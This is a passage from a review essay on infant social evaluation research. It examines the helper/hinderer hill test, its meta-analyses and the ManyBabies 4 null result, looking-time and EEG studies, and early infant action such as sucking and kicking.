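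Publication bias is the other difficulty. Small studies with weak effects tend to go unpublished, since a small study reaches significance only when its effect looks large. This makes a plot of the results against their precision asymmetrical. Margoni and Surian found this asymmetry and applied a method called trim and fill, which adds imaginary studies until the plot is symmetrical. It added 11 and reduced the estimate to 64%, with an interval of 60% to 69%. The missing studies are inferred only from the shape of the plot, so the corrected figure could still be too high, or too low if small and large studies differed for other reasons.

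Margoni and Surian also noticed that 24 of the 61 results came from groups of exactly 16 infants, and that in eight of these groups exactly 12 infants chose the good character. Twelve is the smallest number that is significant at the 0.05 level if one tests only for a preference in the predicted direction. This pattern is less suspicious than it looks. If the true rate of choosing the good character were 71%, the figure they used for comparison, about five of 24 such groups would have a count of exactly 12, and eight or more would about one time in nine. The distribution as a whole did differ from what a single true rate would produce, which could be due to unpublished failures or to real differences between the experiments.

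Hamlin and her collaborators had produced 30 of the 61 results. In their studies an average of 71% of infants chose the good character, compared with 64% in everyone else's. The difference was not quite significant across all the studies (p = 0.07), but it was significant (p = 0.02) when Margoni and Surian left out the fairness experiments, which Hamlin's group had not run. Salvadori and colleagues had already suggested such a "lab effect". An experienced team may know things about handling babies that methods sections leave out. It may also bias results toward what it expects through many small decisions, such as when a baby is too fussy or whether a touch counts as a choice. The precautions in Hamlin's procedure reduce this risk considerably.

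The bigger problem is the small sample. With 16 infants, at least 13 must choose the Helper for a two-sided test to give a p-value below 0.05. The table gives the probability that a group of 16 would show a significant preference for the Helper at several true rates of choosing it, and the number of infants needed for an 80% chance of finding that preference.

| True share of infants who prefer the Helper | Chance of a significant result with 16 infants | Chance with 302 infants | Infants needed for an 80% chance |
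|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 40% | Over 99% | About 30 |
| 64% | 12% | Over 99% | About 100 |
| 58% | 5% | 78% | About 300 |
| 55% | 3% | 39% | About 780 |

If the true rate is 64%, about seven in eight experiments with 16 infants should fail. It is therefore surprising that so many small experiments succeeded, unless many failures went unpublished or the true rate was much higher in the experiments that succeeded. Failed replications are unsurprising. With 32 infants and a one-sided test, Schlingloff and colleagues would have detected a true rate of 64% only about a third of the time.

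### ManyBabies 4

ManyBabies is a collaboration in which many infant laboratories run the same study, and its fourth project was the hill test. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca, Yuen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a registered report of that project, meaning that reviewers accepted the methods and planned analyses before the team collected the data. Thirty-seven laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months, and the analysis included 567 of them.

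In the social condition, the hill test itself, 149 of 302 infants (49.34%) chose the Helper. In the nonsocial condition, the characters pushed an inanimate object instead, and 148 of 265 infants (55.85%) chose the one that pushed it up. Neither share differed reliably from chance or from the other. If infants choose the Helper because it helped, the share should have been higher in the social condition, but it was 6.5 percentage points lower.

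A simple 95% interval for the share of infants who chose the Helper (149 of 302) runs from about 44% to 55%. The Bayes factor that Schlingloff and colleagues used, with every strength of preference equally likely under the alternative, is about 13.5 in favor of chance. The Bayes factor in favor of chance is about 700,000 when the alternative is that 64% of infants prefer the Helper in this version of the test, but only about 7 when the alternative is 55%. ManyBabies 4 therefore nearly rules out a preference as large as the meta-analysis suggested, at least for this version of the hill test. It doesn't rule out a preference too small to explain much about how babies choose whom to interact with.

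In the team's Bayesian analysis, the model with an informative prior estimated that the social condition raised the share choosing the Helper, although in the raw data that share was lower than in the control. These results are compatible because the model averages the data with the prior, weighting each by its precision. A prior assigns a probability to each effect size before the data come in, and this one drew on earlier research, which had pointed to a clear preference for Helpers.

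An example with invented prior values shows how a prior can change the sign of an estimate. On the log-odds scale, where zero means no difference between the conditions, the raw difference in ManyBabies 4 is about −0.26, with a standard error of 0.17. Suppose the prior is centered on +0.75, the log-odds equivalent of Margoni and Surian's 68%, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The data would have about twice the weight of the prior, but the prior is much further from zero, so the combined estimate would be about +0.06. A small positive estimate from such a model reflects what researchers believed before the study. The raw shares, or a model whose prior favors neither direction, are better guides to what the 567 infants did.

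The team excluded 451 of 1,018 infants (44%), which is normal for the method. Salvadori and colleagues excluded 49% of the infants in their first experiment and 38% in their second, for reasons such as fussing, choosing neither puppet or both, and experimenter error. Schlingloff and colleagues excluded 37%. Exclusions could hide a preference only if the excluded infants would have chosen differently from the rest. If the team excluded the same share from both conditions, about 82% of the excluded infants would have had to prefer the Helper to bring the overall rate up to 64%. There is no obvious reason why infants who cried or would not choose would have favored the Helper so strongly.

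*Correction to “Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers”* (2025) withdrew the original article's statement that infants who habituated were more likely to choose the Helper or the upward pusher than infants who did not (53.29% against 49.21%). Because of the way the team had coded the conditions, the statistic behind that statement described only the nonsocial condition. Across both conditions, habituation had no reliable effect, and the Bayes factor of 1.73 in favor of no effect is almost no evidence either way. The main results and conclusions did not change.

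In the corrected numbers, the effect of habituation on the log-odds scale was 0.70 in the nonsocial condition and averaged 0.20 over the two conditions, so it must have been about −0.30 in the social condition. Infants who had watched the helping and hindering until they lost interest were, if anything, less likely to choose the Helper than those who had not. The difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that infants would have preferred the Helper if they had taken in more of what they were shown.

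Lucca and colleagues conclude that the preference for helpers is weaker than earlier studies suggested, does not exist, or develops later. Later development would matter most for the order of judging and acting, because a preference that emerged only in the second year would no longer appear months before infants begin to help. The existing evidence does not favor this possibility. Margoni and Surian found that the preference did not change with age between 4 and 32 months, and the 15-month-olds in Budapest showed no preference.

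### How 64% and 49% can both be reported

Meta-analyses still find a preference. *Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited*, an update of Margoni and Surian's work, pools 181 results from 4,036 infants aged up to 32 months and includes looking preferences as well as reaching. Its estimate is 64% (interval 61% to 68%). An unpublished analysis by a graduate student, Tan (2024), in *Prosocial evaluation*, gives a lower estimate of 58% for manual choice (interval 56% to 61%). Tan's search ended in 2023, before the ManyBabies results came out, so those results did not lower the estimate.

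The intervals from the update and ManyBabies 4 do not overlap, but the two estimates measure different things. The update's 64% is an average over many shows, ages and methods, whereas the 49% in ManyBabies 4 comes from one show and one method. Margoni and Surian found that 77% of children chose the good character after seeing it give and another take, 69% after fair and unfair sharing, and 63% after helping and hindering. An average over all of these can be well above chance even if children show no preference in the ManyBabies version of the hill test.

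Meta-analysis also limits the influence of a large study. When true rates vary between experiments, the standard method weights each result by 1/(*v* + *s*), where *v* is the variance between experiments and *s* is the result's sampling variance. In Margoni and Surian's data, *v* was 0.27 on the log-odds scale. For a group of 16 infants with a true rate of 64%, *s* is also about 0.27, so the weight is about 1.9. For the 302 infants in the social condition of ManyBabies 4, *s* is only 0.013, so the weight is about 3.5. The larger group has 19 times as many infants but less than twice the weight. This weighting is sensible if the experiments measure different effects. If the variation comes largely from small studies that laboratories published because they found the effect, the weighting gives those studies far too much influence.

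In the update, studies with larger samples found smaller effects, which is the usual sign of publication bias, although the abstract reports that none was detected. Larger studies may have found smaller effects for other reasons, for example because they more often used films or were run by inexperienced laboratories. In the 2018 data, the link between sample size and effect disappeared without two unusually large studies, of 54 and 62 infants. Tan found that the pooled effect had shrunk over the years before leveling off around 2018, a common pattern when more careful studies follow a striking discovery.

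ManyBabies 4 was a registered report, so selective publication could not affect its result. That makes it a much better guide than the pooled estimates to what infants do in the version of the hill test it used. For other shows, the pooled estimates are the best available, but a cautious reader would treat 64% as an upper estimate. At Tan's lower figure, 8 more infants in every 100 would choose the good character than if they chose at random. Tan calculates that a study of manual choice would need 224 infants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and a strict two-sided test would need the roughly 300 given in the table. None of the studies Tan included had anywhere near 224 infants.

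### Possible reasons for the null result

Defenders of the original finding have several replies to ManyBabies 4, and some of them are easier to test than others.

The best-supported reply to ManyBabies 4 is that it used films, whereas most of the early experiments used live puppets. Tan found larger effects for live shows than for films in studies of manual choice (p = 0.007), and the updated meta-analysis also found that the mode of delivery made a difference, though the difference was not significant in the 2018 data (p = 0.09). However, these comparisons are between studies that differ in many other ways. For example, Hamlin's laboratory tends to find larger effects and staged many of its shows live, so the laboratory might account for part of the apparent advantage of live shows. *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (Hamlin, 2015) also found a clear preference with videos,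 and the live box shows in Budapest produced no reliable effect. Randomly assigning infants to a live show or a film of it would decide the question.

The missing bounce is a difficult explanation for defenders of the hill test to use. The Climber in the ManyBabies films did not bounce at the top, and infants may have needed that celebration to understand that it had got what it wanted. But if the preference disappears without the bounce, Scarf and colleagues' view that infants simply like the bounce becomes more plausible. Anyone who defends the hill test with Hamlin's no-bounce experiment also cannot blame the missing bounce for the test's failure. A large study could test the effect of the bounce by varying it separately from the Climber's gaze.

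The films also moved faster than the original show, which may have made the Climber's struggle harder to follow. An experiment with two speeds could test this directly. The team's analysis of habituation gives some indirect evidence against it, because infants who found the events hard to follow should have done better with more time to take them in, and those who reached the habituation criterion did not. The percentages in the correction imply that 441 of the 567 infants reached it, so most had seen the events often enough to grow bored, though an infant can grow bored with a film without having followed its story.

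The hill test may just be a poor way to detect a real ability. Margoni and Surian's comparison of shows supports this, since helping and hindering gave the smallest effects, and Tan also found smaller effects for them than for giving and taking. In the larger update, though, the preference was largely stable across types of show. For more than a decade the hill test was the leading evidence that babies judge others, because its first results were close to 100%. But if the test is weak, those results were partly luck, and the same may be true of other striking results from small groups, including some of the sophisticated ones about knowledge and intention.

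The COVID-19 pandemic might have changed the infants. Babies who grew up seeing few strangers, many of them masked, could have been slower to learn about social behavior, or more wary of an unfamiliar adult holding out two toys. Researchers could check this by comparing infants from places and months with different restrictions. But the pandemic cannot explain the earlier failures to replicate, because Salvadori and colleagues published theirs in 2015, and Schlingloff and colleagues tested their infants between January and May 2018.

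In the newest replication, published in July 2026, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin showed 11-month-olds films of the ball show over Zoom and measured which character they looked at more. The experiment was preregistered and used no live puppets, and nobody was in the room to offer a choice. The infants preferred to look at the Helper, which is some evidence against the view that films are to blame. But when a character acted inconsistently in one of the five events, the results were mixed if that event came last, and there was no sign of a preference if it came first. The experiment also came from the laboratory with the strongest record of positive results, and it measured looking rather than reaching. No multi-laboratory study of the ball show, live or filmed, appears to have been published, although an independent team would have the best chance of finding the preference with that show.

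## Looking-time and brain studies

Infants cannot reliably reach until about 4 months, so claims about how younger infants judge others rest mainly on where they look. Gaze could show that infants evaluate others well before they can act in most ways, but a longer look may mean liking, wariness, surprise, or just that there is more to look at.

### Three-month-olds

To find out whether looking agrees with reaching, Hamlin and colleagues reviewed videotapes of 11 of the 6-month-olds from the first hill test. All 11 had reached for the Helper, and 10 had looked longer at it beforehand. This is weaker support than it seems, because people usually look at what they are about to pick up. And since none of these infants chose the Hinderer, the tapes can't show whether an infant who preferred it would have looked at it longer.

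In the main experiment, 12 three-month-olds watched the live hill show until they habituated. An experimenter then held both shapes about half a meter from the infant's face for 30 seconds. On average, the infants looked at the Helper for 13.1 seconds and at the Hinderer for 6.2, and 10 of the 12 looked longer at the Helper. Another 12 infants saw the shapes push a lifeless circle and had no reliable preference.

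A second experiment, with 24 more infants, compared each character with a neutral one. Infants looked at the neutral character for 12.3 seconds and the Hinderer for 2.9 seconds, but they looked about equally at the neutral character (8.6 seconds) and the Helper (8.2 seconds). Hamlin and colleagues concluded that 3-month-olds avoid characters that hinder but are not yet drawn to characters that help. With 12 infants in each group, the evidence for that contrast is weak. Ten infants favored the neutral character over the Hinderer, and six favored the Helper over the neutral character. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19), although the comparison of looking times was significant.

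### Newborns

In *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025) tested 90 babies aged 4 to 7 days at a hospital in Catania, Italy. Each baby sat on a parent's lap, 30 cm from a screen where two short films looped side by side for a minute, then swapped sides for another minute. Newborns see poorly at a distance, but Hamlin, who worked on the study, explains in UBC's *Kindness counts—even to a five-day-old baby* that they see fairly well up close and that motion captures their attention.

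The films showed plain grey balls without faces. In the first experiment, one ball either moved up to another and stayed there or moved toward it and then backed away. The second experiment used a simple version of the hill test. A ball started halfway up a slope, moved upward and slipped back twice, and then another ball pushed it to the top or to the bottom. For the control groups, the ball that was approached or pushed never moved by itself. The third experiment repeated the helping and hindering films with a new group of babies.

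| Experiment | Receiving ball | Looking at approach or helping | Looking at avoidance or hindering | Babies who looked longer at approach or helping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, approach and avoidance | Moves by itself | 44.5 s | 25.1 s | 14 of 18 |
| 1, control | Inert | 30.6 s | 30.8 s | 8 of 18 |
| 2, helping and hindering | Moves by itself | 45.6 s | 30.1 s | 14 of 18 |
| 2, control | Inert | 31.6 s | 37.5 s | 6 of 18 |
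| 3, repeat of 2 | Moves by itself | 45.2 s | 28.2 s | 14 of 18 |

Fourteen out of 18 is the smallest majority that is significant in a two-sided test. If 78% of newborns have this preference, all three groups would reach 14 only about one time in four, so the results are somewhat lucky but not suspicious. Geraci and colleagues preregistered the third experiment, and the person who coded the babies' gaze did not know which film was on which side. They had planned to repeat the control, but Geraci changed universities and lost access to newborns. The researchers told parents not to speak to or interact with the baby, but the published procedure does not mention asking them to close their eyes, as parents do in the hill test. A parent who can see the films might turn a newborn slightly without meaning to.

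Young (2025), in an article for the British Psychological Society, suggests two other explanations. Babies in the first experiment may have watched the approaching ball because it looked like a threat, and those in the second may have watched the ball going uphill because it seemed to defy gravity. Babies in the control group also saw a ball go uphill and did not look at it for longer, but Young points out that they watched less overall, which could have affected the result. The difference in total watching time was small (about 69 seconds against 76) and not significant. In the first minute, the control group looked longer at the ball going downhill (22.8 seconds against 12.9). Gravity is therefore an unlikely explanation, though this result also means the control babies were not indifferent to how the balls moved.

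Geraci and colleagues raise the possibility that newborns may simply prefer to watch movements that match. The helping ball pushes the other ball in the direction it was already trying to go, while the hindering ball pushes it back. The control cannot rule out such a preference, because an inert ball makes no movement for the other ball to match.

The balls also looked alike. The babies compared two events and, unlike infants in the hill test, did not have to remember which character had done what. Even if they understood the films as showing help and hindrance, they showed only a preference for watching help.

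It would be surprising if 5-day-olds had a preference that ManyBabies 4 could not find in hundreds of infants aged 5 to 10 months, although that project measured reaching. Hamlin discussed the conflict on the podcast It's Innate, in the episode *Moral kombat (with Kiley Hamlin)* (2026). According to the episode notes, she has recently struggled to replicate classic findings in the laboratory, but not online. No other laboratory appears to have published a replication of the newborn study, so the result depends on 54 babies from one hospital. If it holds up, some sensitivity to helping comes months before reaching, but not before all action, since newborns already suck for milk and turn their eyes toward what interests them.

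### Looking ahead to the goal

In replying to Scarf and colleagues, Hamlin assumed that infants prefer the Helper only if they understand the Climber's goal. In *Mechanisms of social evaluation in infancy*, Tan and Hamlin (2021) used an eye tracker to look for signs of that understanding in 34 five-month-olds. The infants watched six films of the hill show, in which the Climber looked uphill and never bounced. They then saw a picture of the Helper and the Hinderer side by side for 30 seconds, and afterward saw the whole sequence again.

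Over both pictures combined, 17 of the 34 infants looked longer at the Helper. On the second picture alone, 23 did, and the infants looked longer at the Helper on average (p = 0.02). Tan and Hamlin had not planned to analyze the pictures separately, but they suggest that six films may have been too few for the infants to take in the story.

While the Climber was struggling, 13 of the 34 infants shifted their gaze between the Climber and the empty hilltop. These infants later spent 57.5% of their looking time on the Helper, significantly more than half. Across all 34 infants, the more often an infant made such shifts, the more it favored the Helper (a correlation of 0.46). The total time an infant spent watching the films did not predict its preference, so this was not just because some infants paid more attention to everything.

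There are reasons for caution. Tan and Hamlin had planned to examine gaze shifts to the hilltop, but not to analyze separately the infants who made them. They correlated 21 measures of looking with the preference and found four significant correlations, when chance alone would produce about one. The eye tracker registered the infants' gaze only 47% of the time on average, so it may have missed some infants who looked at the hilltop. An infant who looks at the hilltop may be following the Climber's gaze or movement without understanding that the Climber has a goal.

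If the finding is right, studies that average over all infants will underestimate the preference of those who follow the story. That could explain some null results, but probably not ManyBabies 4. If 38% of infants understood the goal, as in this sample, and three-quarters of them chose the Helper while the other 62% chose at random, about 60% of all infants would choose the Helper. That is well above the 44% to 55% consistent with the ManyBabies results.

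### Expecting fairness and help

Studies of fairness mostly use violation of expectation, so researchers take a long look at an unfair division as surprise, not liking.

Schmidt and Sommerville (2011), in *Fairness expectations and altruistic sharing in 15-month-old human infants*, showed infants films of an adult dividing crackers or milk between two people. The infants looked longer when one person got more. Sloane, Baillargeon and Premack (2012), in *Do infants have a sense of fairness?*, had an experimenter give two items to a pair of animated puppets. Infants of 19 months looked longer when one puppet got both. They looked about equally at the two outcomes if the puppets were lifeless, or if the experimenter only lifted covers to reveal items already in front of the puppets. These controls matter because an equal division is also more symmetrical, and infants who cared only about symmetry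 should have looked longer at the unequal division in every version.

In a second experiment by Sloane and colleagues, two people had a chore to do. Infants of 21 months expected the experimenter to reward both equally if both had worked, but were surprised by equal rewards if one had done everything while the other played. By that age, infants seem to consider who worked as well as whether the rewards are equal.

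In *Do infants in the first year of life expect equal resource allocations?*, Buyukozer Dawkins, Sloane and Baillargeon (2019) found that much younger infants expect equal division, but only in very simple scenes. Both 9-month-olds and 4-month-olds looked longer when an experimenter gave two cookies to one puppet and none to the other than when each puppet got one. With four cookies, 9-month-olds looked about equally long at a two-two split and a three-one split. Infants may have trouble keeping track of four cookies, or they may notice only when someone gets nothing.

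Violation-of-expectation results like these do not show that infants approve of what they expect. Infants may have learned how people usually share. *Infants make moral character inferences in multi-agent social interactions* cites a study in which 12- to 15-month-olds with siblings had stronger expectations of fair sharing than those without, perhaps because they had seen more sharing. The experiments in which infants choose a fair adult over an unfair one are better evidence of approval, but those infants were at least a year old. The result with 4-month-olds is therefore evidence of an early expectation, and it is still unknown when infants begin to care about fairness.

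Infants can also have expectations about who will help without judging anyone's character. In *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships*, Pepe, Woo and colleagues (2026) showed 14- and 15-month-olds a character struggling to push a boulder uphill. A second character helped, and a third pushed the boulder back down. Later, a wall blocked the first character's way, and either the helper or the hinderer moved it. The 52 infants looked longer when the hinderer moved the wall (20.9 seconds against 17.2), as if they had expected the hinderer to stay unhelpful. When a stranger needed the wall moved, another 52 infants looked about equally long whoever helped (19.4 and 19.6 seconds).

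If infants had decided that the helper was kind, they should have expected it to help the stranger too. Pepe and colleagues conclude that infants read help as a sign that one character cares about another. The null result with the stranger could also mean that the stranger confused the infants, and in a further experiment they did not reliably expect the helper to choose its old partner over a stranger. To address this, a fourth experiment showed infants a helper that favored B over A and C over B, then tested whether they expected it to favor C over A. Pepe and colleagues take the pattern of results as evidence that infants track how strongly a helper cares about each partner, which an infant could do without thinking well of the helper.

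Infants can also show a preference without a matching expectation. Woo and colleagues found that 11-month-olds preferred to look at consistent helpers, but another group of the same age showed no surprise when a character that had behaved one way four times then did the opposite.

### The dispute over what looking means

Researchers thus interpret the same measure in several ways. They take a 3-month-old's short looks at the Hinderer as dislike, and a toddler's long looks at unequal shares as surprise. Kanakogi and colleagues, in their falling-stone experiment, took an 8-month-old's frequent looks at an aggressor as punishment. Each interpretation is reasonable in its own experiment. But if both short and long looks at a wrongdoer can count as a negative judgment, almost any difference in looking will seem to support one, unless researchers predict the direction in advance.

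A study's design can narrow the possible explanations for a difference in looking time. In the study of 3-month-olds, surprise is a poor explanation because both shapes had become familiar during the show and did nothing while the infants looked at them. In the newborn study, the infants watched the events themselves on the screen, so surprise, interest and liking are all still possible.

Paulus's objection to violation of expectation applies especially to social scenes, where faces, movements, objects or outcomes might each attract an infant. Kunin and colleagues, among them Rebecca Saxe of MIT, could separate two of the possible influences, visual novelty and surprise, because most experiments of this type follow the same sequence. Infants see one event repeatedly, then a new event that makes sense and a new event that does not. The rise in looking time from the last repetition to the sensible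 event measures the effect of novelty, and the further difference between the sensible and the strange event measures that of surprise.

The two effects also varied independently across infants. Those whose interest fell more during the repetitions responded more strongly to visual novelty but no more strongly to surprise. Paulus's point about individual experiments still applies, because an average over 76 studies cannot show which feature of a given scene the infants noticed. The studies were also about how objects move and what agents are trying to do, so the result supports the method in general more than it supports any finding about fairness or helping.

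Two tests for publication bias gave mixed results. In one, surprise effects were suspiciously large in small studies, but visual novelty effects, which nobody had been trying to prove, were not. The other showed no bias in either effect.

Research on whether toddlers understand beliefs has followed a similar course to the hill test. *Action anticipation through attribution of false belief by 2-year-olds* (Southgate, Senju and Csibra, 2007) reported that 25-month-olds looked ahead to where a person wrongly believed an object to be. This suggested that toddlers understand false beliefs about two years before they can pass the usual spoken tests. Several laboratories then failed to replicate the finding. ManyBabies 2, a project of the collaboration that later ran the large hill test, addresses the simpler question of whether toddlers distinguish knowledge from ignorance. It compares where 18-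 to 27-month-olds and adults look when an agent has seen where its target went and when it has not. If toddlers look in different places in the two cases, that would show that they make this distinction, but the claim about false beliefs would still need its own test.

The parallel bears on whether judging develops before acting because both literatures began with a small study that detected an ability through gaze at a much younger age than it appeared in speech or deliberate choice. If the gaze result is unreliable, so is the evidence for a gap between those ages.

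### Brain activity

Brain recordings might show what kind of processing goes with a look. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Researchers studying helping and hindering have mainly used two EEG signals. The P400 is a wave that occurs about 400 milliseconds after a picture appears, and researchers associate it with social perception. Frontal asymmetry is the difference in activity between the left and right sides of the front of the brain, which they take as a sign of wanting to approach something or withdraw from it.

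The toddlers Cowell and Decety tested showed no preference in the hill test, but an asymmetry suggested that they were more inclined to withdraw when they watched hindering than when they watched helping. Gredebäck and colleagues (2015), in *The neuropsychology of infants' pro-social preferences*, found a larger P400 when 6-month-olds saw a picture of the Helper. Tan and Hamlin (2022), in *Infants’ neural responses to helping and hindering scenarios*, used both measures in a larger, preregistered study.

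Two later studies used the box show instead of the hill. Licht, Addabbo and colleagues tested 5-month-olds in *Neural signatures to prosocial and antisocial interactions in young infants*. In *Examining the Robustness of Neural Correlates of Infants’ Sociomoral Evaluations*, presented at the Cognitive Science Society's 2025 conference, Soleimani, Tan and colleagues copied the 2022 study almost exactly, except for the show.

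| Study | Infants | Show | Larger P400 for | Asymmetry between helping and hindering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cowell and Decety | 25, aged 12 to 24 months | Hill | None reported | Yes |
| Gredebäck and colleagues | 14, aged 6 months | Hill | Helper | None reported |
| Tan and Hamlin | 74, aged 6 or 12 months | Hill | Hinderer | At 6 months only |
| Licht and colleagues | 24, aged 5 months | Box | Neither | None reported |
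| Soleimani and colleagues | 73, aged 6 or 12 months | Box | Hinderer | No |

The asymmetry looks unreliable. It appeared in toddlers and 6-month-olds who watched the hill show, but not in 12-month-olds who watched the same show, nor at either age with the box. The P400 has been more consistent. The two largest studies used different shows, and both found a larger P400 for the Hinderer. Soleimani and colleagues had predicted this direction beforehand. But both studies come from Hamlin's laboratory, and neither result is strong (p = 0.03 and p = 0.04). Soleimani and colleagues also excluded 106 infants, more than they kept, mostly for fussing or not paying attention. Such losses are common in infant EEG.

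The first P400 result, from only 14 infants, was the opposite. Tan and Hamlin reasonably trust the larger sample more, and suggest the P400 may reflect how much an infant sees a character as an agent acting on purpose. If so, the wave shows infants see the Hinderer as more of an agent, not that they disapprove of it.

Soleimani and colleagues argue that the response is social because another wave, the Nc, which they associate with attention, did not differ significantly between the characters. That is some evidence against a general difference in attention, but it doesn't show that attention was equal, and Licht and colleagues did find a difference in the Nc. Soleimani and colleagues discount that result because Licht and colleagues timed their measurement from a picture in which no one had yet helped or hindered.

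After the recording, Tan and Hamlin also offered the infants paper cutouts of the two characters. Only 26 of the 62 infants who chose one picked the Helper. At 6 months, none of the brain measures predicted an infant's choice. At 12 months, infants with a stronger approach signal just after the helping were less likely to choose the Helper, the opposite of what the usual interpretation of that signal predicts. This reversal may mean little, because only 24 infants of that age made a choice and many were fussy after wearing the electrode net. Still, the infants' brains responded differently to the two characters even though the infants showed no preference for the Helper when choosing. The EEG evidence is therefore better support for the view that infants tell helpers from hinderers than for the view that they like helpers more.

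## When infants become able to act

Some kinds of action begin in the first days of life. People who argue that judging comes first usually give ages only for judging, not for acting.

### Sucking for a voice

In 1980, Anthony DeCasper and William Fifer gave newborns a pacifier that played a recording of either their mother or another woman reading aloud, depending on how they sucked. According to *Newborns who calm at their mother's voice often aren't hearing her for the first time*, an article on the parenting website Artful Parent, eight of the ten babies, all under three days old, shifted their sucking toward the pattern that produced their mother's voice. This is weak evidence by itself, because ten babies with no preference would do at least as well about one time in 18.

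Later experiments supported the finding. Moon, Zernzach and Kuhl (2015), in *Mothers say "baby" and their newborns do not choose to listen*, describe studies in which newborns also sucked to hear their mother's ordinary conversation and to hear her language rather than a foreign one. Newborns also sucked to hear a rhyme their mother had recited during pregnancy, even when another woman read it. DeCasper and Fifer's babies had spent at most 12 hours with their mothers after birth, so they had probably learned the voice in the womb.

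To succeed at this task, a baby has to prefer one sound and also control its sucking. *A Melodic Contour Repeatedly Experienced by Human Near-Term Fetuses* describes a version in which the baby hears one sound if it sucks after a short delay and another after a long one. A baby that preferred one sound but could not adjust its timing would look the same as a baby with no preference.

Newborns can also recognize a sound without acting to get it. Moon and colleagues played 36 newborns recordings of the word "baby", spoken by their mother in some minutes and by a stranger in others. The babies sucked about equally often for both (28.7 and 27.0 times a minute), although earlier studies had shown that newborns' brains respond differently to the two voices saying that word. Newborns can also tell their father's voice from another man's, yet they don't suck more to hear it. Moon and colleagues suggest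 that the single word was not rewarding enough to work for. If so, brain recordings can show that newborns notice a difference between voices, but a behavior such as sucking is needed to show that they care which one they hear.

### Kicking at a mobile

The best-known test of early action comes from the American psychologist Carolyn Rovee-Collier. An experimenter ties a ribbon from the infant's foot to a mobile above the crib, so that the mobile moves when the infant kicks. Infants of two to four months come to kick more than before. *Making the World Behave* reviews some fifty years of this research.

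In *Meaning from movement and stillness*, Sloan, Jones and Kelso (2023) used motion capture to track 16 infants aged three to four months. At first, a mobile hung still. Then the experimenter made it turn regardless of what the infant did, and the infants moved their feet 34% less, often freezing to watch. Next, the experimenter connected one foot to the mobile with ribbons for up to six minutes. That foot traveled an average of 6.4 meters in the first minute and 10.1 meters in each infant's most active minute. After the experimenter detached the ribbons, the foot still traveled 10.3 meters a minute, though it no longer moved the mobile.

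Sloan and colleagues infer that the infants expected the mobile to respond and were trying to get it moving again. The averages are weaker evidence than they look. An infant's most active minute is bound to be high because it is the highest of several. The infants' feet moved 6.1 meters a minute while the experimenter controlled the mobile, so if the 34% drop refers to the same measure, they had moved about 9.2 meters a minute at the start. In that case, the rate after disconnection was only about 12% higher than before the infants had seen the mobile move. Some of what looks like an effort to restart the mobile may just be infants moving again because they no longer had anything to freeze at.

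The records of individual infants are more persuasive. One boy doubled his activity within about a minute, as if he had suddenly discovered he was in control, while a girl was still speeding up gradually after six minutes. These two infants would look the same under the traditional criterion for learning.

Researchers disagree about how much the infants understand. *Making the World Behave* describes computer simulations in which kicking increases through reward alone, without any representation of cause and effect. *6-Month-Old Infants' Sensitivity to Contingency in a Variant of the Mobile Paradigm* (Tcaci Popescu, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) notes that the task has worked in many experiments in infants' homes but seems less robust in laboratories.

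### Why learning from reward takes both abilities

Even if infants learn to kick through reward alone, they need to evaluate as well as act. Suppose *V* is the value an infant has learned to attach to kicking. After each kick, the infant registers how rewarding the result was, *r*, and *V* moves part of the way toward it:

*V* becomes *V* + *α*(*r* − *V*),

where *α*, a number between 0 and 1, sets the speed of learning. The higher *V* is, the more the infant kicks. If a moving mobile were no more rewarding than a still one, kicking would gain no value from moving it. If *V* had no influence on the legs, the infant could enjoy the mobile enormously and never kick any more than before. Some machine-learning systems, called actor-critics, give these two jobs to separate parts, but a learner needs both before its behavior improves.

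As far as these experiments can show, the simplest forms of the abilities to judge and to act therefore appear together. As with manual choice, the method partly guarantees this result, because it can detect only preferences that the infant is able to act on.

### Reaching, using means and helping

Reaching develops gradually. Van den Berg and Gredebäck (2020), in *The sticky mittens paradigm*, report that newborns slowly extend an arm toward objects, with poor hand-eye coordination. Corbetta and Fagard (2017), in *Infants' Understanding and Production of Goal-Directed Actions*, report that infants first try to reach nearby objects between three and five months. Clear goal-directed reaching usually follows between four and six months. At six months infants can aim ahead of a moving object, and at seven or eight months they turn the hand to fit an object before grasping it.

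Infants learn to use one object to get another later. Van den Berg and Gredebäck date the start of tool use and of manual actions planned in several steps to the second year.

*Sensorimotor Contingencies as a Key Drive of Development*, a review covering babies and robots, makes the best case in this literature for Millidge's order. It concludes that infants under about nine months can prefer one stimulus to another and predict what their movements will do, but cannot use that knowledge to choose an action. Near the end of the first year, they can choose an action if something in view reminds them of it, such as a motionless mobile. They cannot choose an action to bring about a result they don't currently see or hear until near the end of the second year. On this account, children have preferences for well over a year before they can deliberately pursue them.

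This is a demanding standard for action. Psychologists often apply it to animals by teaching them to press a lever for food, then making the food unappealing. An animal that stops pressing was doing it to get the food, while one that continues is acting from habit. A newborn's sucking and a three-month-old's kicking may well be habits. But the standard for evaluation should then be equally demanding. Enjoying a voice while it plays is much easier than wanting to hear a voice that is absent, so the fair comparison is between wanting something absent and acting to obtain it.

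Helping requires an infant to act on another person's goal. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello showed in 2006 that 18-month-olds will help an unfamiliar adult, for instance by picking up a marker that the adult has dropped and is straining to reach. In the control version, the adult threw the marker down on purpose, so infants who merely liked handing things over should have done so in both versions. Later work found that 14-month-olds help in simple cases such as this. The infant has to see the adult's outstretched arm as an attempt to get something. *Pro-social cognition* argues that the infant must therefore make sense of the movement as the pursuit of a goal, beyond noticing where the hand is heading.

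Infants may nevertheless help without thinking of it as making someone better off. In *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* (2025), infants watched a character either make another's task easier or perform a similar-looking action that gave little or no help. They did not distinguish the two, and the Bayes factors gave some support to there being no effect. A further experiment showed that infants did understand what the character in need was trying to do. This counts somewhat against the view that babies choose the Helper in the hill test because it helped. A null result in looking times is inconclusive, but it is consistent with children helping before they have much of a concept of help.

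### Sticky mittens

Some experiments suggest that acting comes before judging because infants learn to understand other people's actions by acting themselves. If infants couldn't understand what a reach was for until they had reached for things themselves, they could hardly judge before then whether one character had helped another get what it was reaching for.

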